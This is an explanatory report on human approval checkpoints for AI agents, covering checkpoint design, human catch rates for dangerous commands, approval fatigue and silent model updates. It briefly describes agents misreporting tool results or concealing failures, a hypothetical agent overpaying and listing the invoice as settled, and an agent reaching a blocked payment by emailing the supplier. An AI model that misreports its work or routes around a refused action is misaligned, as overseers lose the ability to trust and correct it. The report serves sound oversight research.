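# Human approval checkpoints for AI agents: design requirements and open problems

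## What is an approval checkpoint, and what does it assume about the agent?

An approval checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent stops work until a person, the approver, decides whether it may go on. The approver can say yes, say no or ask for a change. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. It can run commands, change files, send email or move money. Nobody writes out the order of the steps for it. Coding agents usually stop before they run a command, while agents that do office work may stop before they send a message or a payment.

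Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 include human approval during the run. Their explanation is that nobody can grant all the right permissions before the work begins, so somebody has to judge while it is under way. New sub-goals turn up, and whether an action is safe often depends on facts that no rule covers. For example, deleting every temporary file in a project folder may be harmless or ruinous, depending on how the owner uses the folder. That explanation seems right, but a count of products only shows what vendors ship. Experiments are needed to measure how often approvers stop a harmful request.

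### How an agent works, and where it can stop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies the instructions, tools, memory, settings and permission rules, and carries out the model's chosen actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's goal, the instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is one action for the harness to carry out, such as running a command. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

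Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures, and then requests the contents of two files. It edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The user supplied a goal and a file name, and the model chose each step after the first based on the previous result.

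The model can act only through the harness, so that is the place to stop it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how engineers build harnesses and finds three usual arrangements. The harness can hold a consequential call before it runs, let the agent act but hold the result for inspection before it becomes final, or intervene only when there is a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action. Inspection afterwards is of little use for a bank transfer, which is hard to reverse.

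A held call may pass several checks before it reaches a person. Anthropic's coding agent runs the operator's own scripts first, then the permission rules. Each check can settle the call, pass it along, or send it to a function the application can use to ask a person. A script cannot allow a call that a rule forbids.

### The parts of a checkpoint

Take an invented company, a small furniture maker. Its finance manager gives an agent access to the ledger, the company's email and its bank account, and types: "settle this month's overdue supplier invoices". The agent queries the ledger and gets back eleven overdue invoices. It searches the inbox for each supplier, matches messages to invoices, and calls the payment tool for the first one. A rule in the harness holds every payment, and this appears on the manager's screen:

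> Allow send_payment? Northfield Timber, €18,400.00, account ending 4471. Yes / No

Wang and colleagues classify approval checkpoints by six features: what the person approves, how finely the product divides its requests, what triggers a request, which answers the person can give, how the product limits the number of requests, and how much information it shows. They focus on security and leave out who approves, what runs after approval, and what record remains, all of which are hard to ignore when an agent makes a payment. With these added, a checkpoint has a trigger, a request, evidence, an approver, a set of possible answers, an execution step and a record.

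The trigger is the rule that stops the work. Some products stop before every action. Others let calls run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network, and stop only when a call would reach outside it. Others match calls against a list of dangerous patterns, estimate the risk, or let users write their own rules. A trigger's reliability depends on where it sits. The manager's payment rule sits in the harness and applies whatever the model does. Codex also gives the model written instructions on when to ask the user before running a command, but these work only as well as the model follows them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only its own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A payment tool would probably come from an outside server.

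Triggers also determine how many approval requests a person receives. When people get too many similar, mostly harmless requests, they pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Sandboxes help by reducing the number of requests, and Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in its coding agent. The most common remedy in the products they surveyed is an "always allow" button, which approves future requests in advance, so each click lets the agent do more without review.

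The request is what the approver accepts or rejects. Usually it is a single tool call, and the approver sees a permission prompt. It can also be a batch of related calls, a set of file changes, a wider permission, or a plan for the work. Approving a plan before any of the work starts is called plan approval. For the eleven payments, the manager would either answer eleven permission prompts or approve or reject one plan before the agent opens the inbox.

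The evidence is whatever the approver sees besides the request. Some products show only "allow this action?" and others show the raw command. Better ones add an explanation of the risk, a line-by-line comparison of old and new files, or a summary that expands into detail. Wang and colleagues noticed that the most detailed displays accompany file changes and whole plans, while the most common request, a single command, comes with the least detail.

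The manager's prompt is at the uninformative end of the range, showing only a payee, a sum and four digits of the account number. It would look the same whether that number had been in the ledger for years or came from an email three days ago in which somebody writing as Northfield announced a change of bank. It would also look the same if Northfield had sent a credit note for returned boards that reduced the debt to €16,100, or if a colleague had already paid the invoice last week from another account. The manager cannot tell which messages the agent read, which it missed, or what the other ten payments will look like, so approving the payment is not a judgement on any of these things.

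In most agent products, the approver is the user who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is an odd combination, because the same person wants the job finished and has to guard against the agent doing it. The approver can also be automated, with a model or program deciding in a person's place.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a toolkit developers use to build agents, lists four answers an approver can give: approve the call, edit its details, reject it with a reason, or respond, which means typing an answer to a question the agent has asked. The manual warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the harness passes the words to the model as the result of a successful call. If a manager typed "no, don't pay this" there, the payment would be stopped, but the model would be told that it went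 through. Anthropic offers six answers, including approving the call and remembering the choice, and blocking the call while suggesting an alternative. Neither list includes a way to ask a question before deciding, such as where the account number came from. The closest option is to reject the call and give the question as the reason.

After approval, the harness has to run what the approver saw, and this can fail. LangChain saves the agent's state during the wait, then restores it and evaluates any conditional trigger a second time. If the trigger no longer requires approval, the call runs even if the approver rejected it. LangChain therefore tells developers to write triggers that always give the same result for the same call. A rule that requires approval only outside office hours would break this instruction. If the agent requests a payment at seven in the evening and the manager rejects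 it at nine the next morning, the payment still goes out. LangChain also advises keeping edits to a call small, since after a large change the model may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool more than once.

The last part of a checkpoint is the record. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses that log every model query, tool call and decision, and link each action to what led to it, for audits and incident investigations. The log of an approval also needs to keep what was on the approver's screen, because an entry like "Manager approved, 14:02" is no help six months later without it.

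### Where checkpoints come from

The closest predecessor of the approval checkpoint is the confirmation dialog, such as the box that appears when someone is about to empty a folder. It checks that they meant to do it, and they already know what they asked for. A permission prompt looks almost identical, but the software initiates the action and the person has to work out why.

People in organisations have also long approved one another's work. An engineer who wants to change a running system writes down what will change, the steps involved and how to undo them, and a colleague signs off before the engineer starts. In accounts departments, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, so that one person's mistake or fraud doesn't get through. This works largely because the second employee can look at the same papers and ask the first about them.

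*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale of automation, from a human who does everything to a machine that does the whole task alone. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is how a permission prompt works. At level six, the computer acts unless the human stops it in time. As automation spread through industry, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

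Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervising automated systems goes badly, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose their skill and lose track of the process's current state, yet they have to step in when something is going wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that found even a highly motivated person can keep watching a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. She did not expect the usual remedy of making operators keep a log to work, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

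Bainbridge's hardest objection is that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can only consider whether they look acceptable, so Bainbridge concludes, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." This applies only partly to agents. A finance manager can judge one invoice given the papers and ten minutes, but lacks the papers and the time to do this eleven times. The objection applies in full where an agent outperforms its approver, for example on a long piece of unfamiliar code.

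Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to agents and conclude that extended use erodes the skills that oversight needs. Their evidence is suggestive, but much of it concerns chatbots, essay writing and developers' own reports, and little of it concerns people answering approval requests.

### Three assumptions

These older practices all assume that whatever earned trust yesterday is the same today, that someone can list the steps in advance, and that errors are recognizable. None of these assumptions was ever wholly true, since staff change and projects go off plan. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failing process by correcting for the drift until nobody can recover it, which is why she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The assumptions still held well enough for people to rely on them, but all three are less reliable for an agent.

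A clerk who handled invoices properly in October will mostly do the same in November. But an agent's conduct depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and the text so far, and any of these can change while the product name stays the same. Bolin mentions that the outside servers that supply tools to Codex can change their list of tools mid-conversation, and when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A provider may also update the model without announcing it. The manager's good experience last month is therefore evidence about a system that may have since changed.

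The manager also cannot read the steps beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the possible action sequences and failures, because agents exist to work without step-by-step instructions. Refusing a step does not determine what the agent does next. When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the manager refuses the payment to Northfield, the agent may next email Northfield to ask for another way to pay, and the rule on the payment tool does not cover email.

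An agent's errors can be harder to spot than a crashed program or, often, a clerk's muddled spreadsheet, because a language model's output reads well whether or not it is right. Mitchell and colleagues describe models that call a real tool with the wrong details or misreport what a tool returned, in a form that is plausible and hard to verify. They also cite work on agents whose reports conceal failures. In the invoice case, the agent might miss the credit note, pay Northfield €18,400 instead of the €16,100 owed, mark the invoice as settled and list all eleven suppliers as paid. The ledger would still balance, with the credit note left in the inbox and never entered.

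## How often do people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it?

On the evidence so far, people rarely catch a harmful action when asked to approve it. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, and about one in seven refused it. People who have been warned to expect trouble do much better, but they also refuse many harmless commands.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

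Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

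Of the 1,053 testers asked to approve a harmful command, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic also put the same commands to auto mode, the automated approver in its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its rate stayed level however long the session ran. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The other two cells of the comparison follow by subtraction:

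| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only about 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through, where their help would have been most useful. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't support the hope that a person will catch what the model misses.

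With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but the figure may not match how often people catch harmful commands in their own work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. However, they knew they were under evaluation, and the command was clearly dangerous, so they would probably have caught a subtler one less often. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because testers who got through fifty prompts were quick clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands testers refused, so it's hard to tell people who read the command and misjudged it from people who never read it.

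Anthropic also had a product to promote. The article announces that auto mode will be the default for new sessions on most paid plans, and says that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. It compares auto mode with people as they usually behave, which is a low standard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approves every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that people clicking "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11%. He also calls for independent confirmation of a separate claim, about attacks hidden in what the agent reads.

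Anthropic also looked at real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but this is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

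### People who were told to look

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) is a developer's report on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. They know that some commands are hostile, and about 34% of those they see are.

The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players missed obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, only 11.7% of the time, but they missed commands that read stored passwords and keys 35% of the time. They did worst on a request to run a script with an innocent name, which 64.7% of players approved even though the log just above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside server.

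This vigilance also led players to block safe commands, including a routine one that clears old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Players stopped about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of their clearly dangerous ones. The groups and the commands differed, and the game awarded points for suspicion, unlike ordinary work. Still, so large a gap is hard to explain by differences in knowledge, because most developers can probably recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one.

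### Approval rates and what people switch off

Vendors usually publish the share of all prompts that users approve, not the share of harmful actions they catch. Anthropic's March account put the approval rate at 93% for Claude Code, and its August article put it at 97%. Anthropic interprets the higher figure as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but an approval rate can't show it, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

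Suppose one developer answers 2,000 prompts a month, about ninety each working day, and four of them are dangerous. The four are an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A perfect approver would approve 1,996 prompts, or 99.8%. Someone who never looked would approve 100%. In general, if a share *d* of requests is dangerous, and the approver has catch rate *c* and false-positive rate *f*, the approval rate is

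1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

With *d* at 0.002, raising *c* from zero to one changes the approval rate by only a fifth of a percentage point. An approval rate of 97% means sixty refusals in the month. At most four of those can have stopped something dangerous, so at least 56 were refusals of harmless requests, perhaps because the developer wanted the work done another way. The approval rate is therefore compatible with catching every dangerous action or none. The rise from 93% to 97% is also poor evidence of growing carelessness, since the mix of users and prompts may have changed in between. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which is somewhat more informative.

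The table shows what would get through if the catch rates above applied to the same 2,000 prompts, assuming each dangerous request has an equal and independent chance of being stopped.

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Dangerous requests approved per month | Per year | Chance of at least one in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 3.8 | 46 | over 99.9% |
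| 13.6% | all of Anthropic's testers | 3.5 | 41 | over 99.9% |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | 3.3 | 40 | 99.9% |
| 66.3% | players of the scalex.dev game | 1.3 | 16 | 81% |
| 89% | auto mode | 0.4 | 5 | 37% |

The game's rate is surely too high for this developer, since one in three commands the players saw was a threat, compared with one in five hundred here. Reading each prompt carefully for half a minute would also take the developer nearly seventeen hours a month to find four bad requests.

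Many people turn off some approval prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do whatever a shell command can. The share with such rules was growing by about five points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some time either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

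These choices are firmer evidence of approval fatigue than any approval rate, because people had to go out of their way to make them. They also mean the catch rates above cover only the prompts that still reach a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some reports fall under both). Because the study covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often review works.

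### Why people say yes

People quickly become habituated to repeated warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people while they viewed security warnings and found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas after only the second exposure. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Outside the laboratory, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tracked people's responses to permission warnings for three weeks and found that adherence fell substantially.

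People can easily get used to permission prompts because the box stays the same and only the command inside it changes. By the third of the furniture company's eleven payments, the finance manager knows the layout, and only the supplier's name and the sum differ. Anderson's and Vance's groups both found that warnings hold attention better when their appearance changes, and in Vance's field experiment adherence to such warnings was still high after three weeks. At ninety prompts a day, though, people might well get used to the changes too.

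Rarity itself also makes people miss things. Psychologists have studied this effect for two decades with search tasks like airport baggage screening, where hardly any bag holds a weapon. In these experiments, making targets rare can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell targets from everything else) from criterion (how much evidence someone wants before reporting a target). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion a lot, so people wanted much more evidence before reporting a target.

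Leaning towards yes makes an approver catch fewer dangerous requests, even if their ability to tell them from harmless ones stays the same. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures that ability as the distance between the two kinds of request on the approver's internal scale of suspicion, in standard deviations. An approver with a *d′* of 2 and no lean either way stops 84% of dangerous requests and 16% of harmless ones, which means about 317 needless refusals over the developer's month. If the approver leans towards yes until needless refusals drop to 1%, or twenty a month, the catch rate falls to 37%. The lean is easy to understand, because a needless refusal wastes time immediately, while a missed danger may never come to light. It would also account for part of the gap between the warned players and the unwarned testers.

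Caruso and colleagues found no evidence that professionals such as radiologists are immune to the shift, and telling people after every trial whether they were right made it larger. Approvers get similar, unplanned feedback each time they approve a command and nothing breaks. The pooled estimate is probably somewhat too large, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2–5% of trials, well above the developer's 0.2%, and larger drops in frequency were associated with larger shifts.

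A competing explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether their thoughts had been elsewhere. To the researchers' surprise, mind wandering explained most of the effect of rarity. Breaks or changes of task at a checkpoint can help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but they do little for an alert reviewer who has sensibly concluded that nearly everything is safe. Both studies concern looking for objects or shapes, and reading a shell command takes more thought, so neither shows how much each cause contributes when people review agents' actions.

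Automation bias adds to both. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They pair it with anchoring, the finding that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. A permission prompt always shows the agent's choice first. The finance manager is asked only whether €18,400 is all right, not how much the company owes Northfield Timber.

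Prompts also appear when the agent reaches a risky step, which may be when the approver is busy. Brigham Young University's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016) describes a study, run jointly with Google Chrome engineers, in which up to 90% of people disregarded warnings that appeared while they were typing, watching a video or uploading files. The researchers attribute this to the brain's limited capacity to do even two simple tasks at once. Agents are likely to interrupt people in the same way, since much of their appeal is that you can do other work while they run.

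Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under deadline pressure. Some tools learn from past approvals what to allow in future, and the study warns that if those approvals came from habit or haste, the tool will learn a preference the user never had. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that even people who run tests and inspect the output miss errors that look right.

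### Does overseeing agents wear away the skill it needs?

Approvers who tire during a session recover after a rest. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a slower loss of skill, and people also take shortcuts as they lose skill. For example, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Judging an agent's request takes the same knowledge as doing the work, so approvers who lose that knowledge get worse at judging requests.

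The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate models partly on signals from users, including approvals. Tired approvers tend to say yes to whatever reads smoothly, so a system trained on their answers could learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvers even less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval counts as success. The paper reports no case of this loop in a deployed agent.

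Anthropic's experiment can't show whether approvers lose skill, because the catch rate fell within a single session, which is consistent with fatigue. To test for skill loss, researchers would have to follow the same approvers for months and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes approvers think before they accept a proposal, for instance by having them record their own answer before they see the agent's.
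- Decision design saves attention for the requests that need it. It sets limits on what the agent may do alone, groups related actions into one review and leaves to machines whatever needs no judgement.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of flagging attention, such as review times that shrink while approvals hold steady, and plants known errors to see whether approvers catch them.
- Training keeps people doing the underlying task without AI now and then, and teaches them which errors to expect.
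- Workload and scheduling covers breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts.
- Role design gives the job to someone who knows the work, gains nothing from a yes and has no output target to meet.

At the furniture company, role design might mean that the bookkeeper sets the agent to work and the finance manager releases the payments, as in the old accounts-department rule. Mitchell and colleagues point out that separate roles, breaks, rotation and planted errors have an advantage over the other measures because they don't depend on the approver's judgement at the moment of approval, which is what fails. There is early evidence that people dislike friction that stops them from over-relying on AI, and with 2,000 prompts a month, any added step would be more likely to push them towards "don't ask again". Monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and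 people can learn to score well on what is monitored without doing the job. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they haven't tested the six groups of measures on people who approve agents' actions.

They also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, whereas an agent proposes actions for the user to authorise, and keeping track of a long plan as it unfolds is much harder. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Data on experienced users are more direct evidence.

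### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

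Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. They let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The catch rates in its later experiment strengthen that argument. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found similarly broad oversight among the 17 experienced developers they interviewed, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

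The interruption figures are weaker evidence. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the data, says that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often, still leaving about 91% of turns alone. Anthropic acknowledges that users who switch off prompts may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more corrections however closely they were watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

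Users who interrupt an agent usually aren't catching a harmful action either. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Less often, they had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic's list of reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. A developer who is good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task can still miss a command that uploads a password.

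Watching also works only if there is time to step in. An agent rewriting the wrong part of a program may take ten minutes, and the user can stop it and undo the changes. A bank transfer is a single call that finishes before anyone can stop it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also noted that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them, and that the same shift might be slower in fields like law, medicine or finance.

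Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people step in when they should. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, 48 participants supervised agents operating live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they were involved. The strategy more reliably affected how often participants encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was still working, that a particular moment called for their judgement.

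## What is an approval worth if the agent can change without notice?

An approver reviewing an agent's hundredth request relies partly on how the first ninety-nine turned out. That is reasonable only if the same agent made all one hundred requests, and a hosted agent may have changed in the meantime.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see, without any disclosure that ties it to a named version and a date. A small unannounced change to a safety filter is therefore silent, but a large change with a version number and release notes is not.

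### What can change

Developers request a model by name. A snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, names one fixed version. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the alias deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The alias is only one of the places where an agent can change:

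| Part | What a change looks like |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | The provider trains the model further, or stores the weights at lower precision to save money |
| Alias target | The same name starts to return a newer snapshot |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The vendor adds or removes an instruction |
| Reasoning effort | The default amount of thinking before an answer goes up or down |
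| Tools | An outside server rewrites a tool's description or moves to another host |
| Memory | The agent saves new notes and reads them in later sessions |
| Context handling | The harness drops or shortens earlier parts of a long session |
| Routing and filters | The provider sends some requests to a different model, or blocks more of them |

An agent can change through its tools alone. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard with a public registry of tool servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in that registry in August 2026 and compared the published versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertise, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while a description or a destination changed. In 370 cases, the server had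 moved to a different host under the same registered name. Most silent changes are probably harmless, since rewording a description counts as one. But the registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so nobody can tell from it when a payment tool starts to work differently.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API, through which developers call the model directly, was unaffected.

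On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog in the product. Users soon said the agent seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

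On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its edits and tool calls. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

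On 16 April, alongside a new, wordier model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Counting the repairs, the agent changed on six dates in under seven weeks, yet someone who used Sonnet 4.6 throughout would have seen the same model name. Two of the changes directly affect approval. A developer who clicked "don't ask again" on 25 March because the agent had been choosing sensible commands was, a day later, trusting an agent that could forget why it was running them. The other change limited the text the agent writes before a tool call, which is often the only explanation the approver gets, so the approver had less to judge by.

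Users noticed first, but each change affected different users at different times, so their complaints looked like a general, uneven decline. Anthropic at first had trouble separating them from the usual variation in feedback. The 26 March bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the people looking for it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

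The company's evaluations also initially failed to reproduce the problems, and several weeks of testing the instruction about length had shown no visible drop. Only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a fall of 3%. Few customers could have measured that, because a tester needs around 3,700 independent tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% success rate from a 67% one.

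### What providers disclose

Anthropic published its account after the fact and in unusual detail. Abraham and Bucknall studied what providers disclose routinely by scoring nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about versions, change logs, model retirement and safety evaluations. The mean score was 44.4% of the maximum, and OpenAI and Cohere scored highest, at about 62%.

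All nine companies offer versioned or dated model identifiers. Five document an identifier that customers can pin to keep requesting the same snapshot, and two list which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight keep a public change log, but the logs cover launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot says which snapshot the chatbot uses.

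Seven of the nine publish safety measurements, yet none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one evaluated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't match these names to snapshots. Anthropic comes closest by naming the exact snapshot it evaluated, but customers still have to take its word that this is the model being served. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so customers can check later that nothing has changed.

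One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author checked the evidence. The 44% is a rough guide because it depends on which questions the scorecard included. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one. However, the scorecard measures disclosure, and a company that discloses few changes could simply be making few.

### Does behaviour shift under a fixed name?

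The broadest evidence comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which describes hourly checks on 189 model endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at ten providers over more than four months. Each check asked for a single word fragment and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible fragments, which should barely move if nothing has changed. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 15% of the total. All but three involved open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because anyone can download the weights. Two of the hosting companies declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a change, but not whether a user would notice it.

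Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent the same 5,400 prompts to a dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and September 2026. The model played a venture investor deciding how much to invest in a startup whose founder varied only in name and university. Taken together, the nine measured effects of name and university differed between the two rounds (p = 0.005), although no single effect survived the strictest correction for multiple tests. A third round five weeks after the second did not differ detectably from it, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the gap. The main weakness is that the 2025 records don't name the model that answered, so its identity has to be inferred from the code that sent the requests.

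A change can also leave some measures of behavior the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put matching questions about moral dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. At the low reasoning setting, the model wrote 279 characters of thinking in June and none in August. With thinking off, one measure of how much the order of the options swayed the answer roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. Another, of how much the answer changed when "approve" became "oppose", stayed at −0.273. The order result rests on only 11 groups of questions, though two larger comparisons showed a similar fall. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights for this model identifier are fixed, but the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling can change. Huang couldn't tell which of these had changed, and concludes that fixing a model's weights does not fix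 its behavior.

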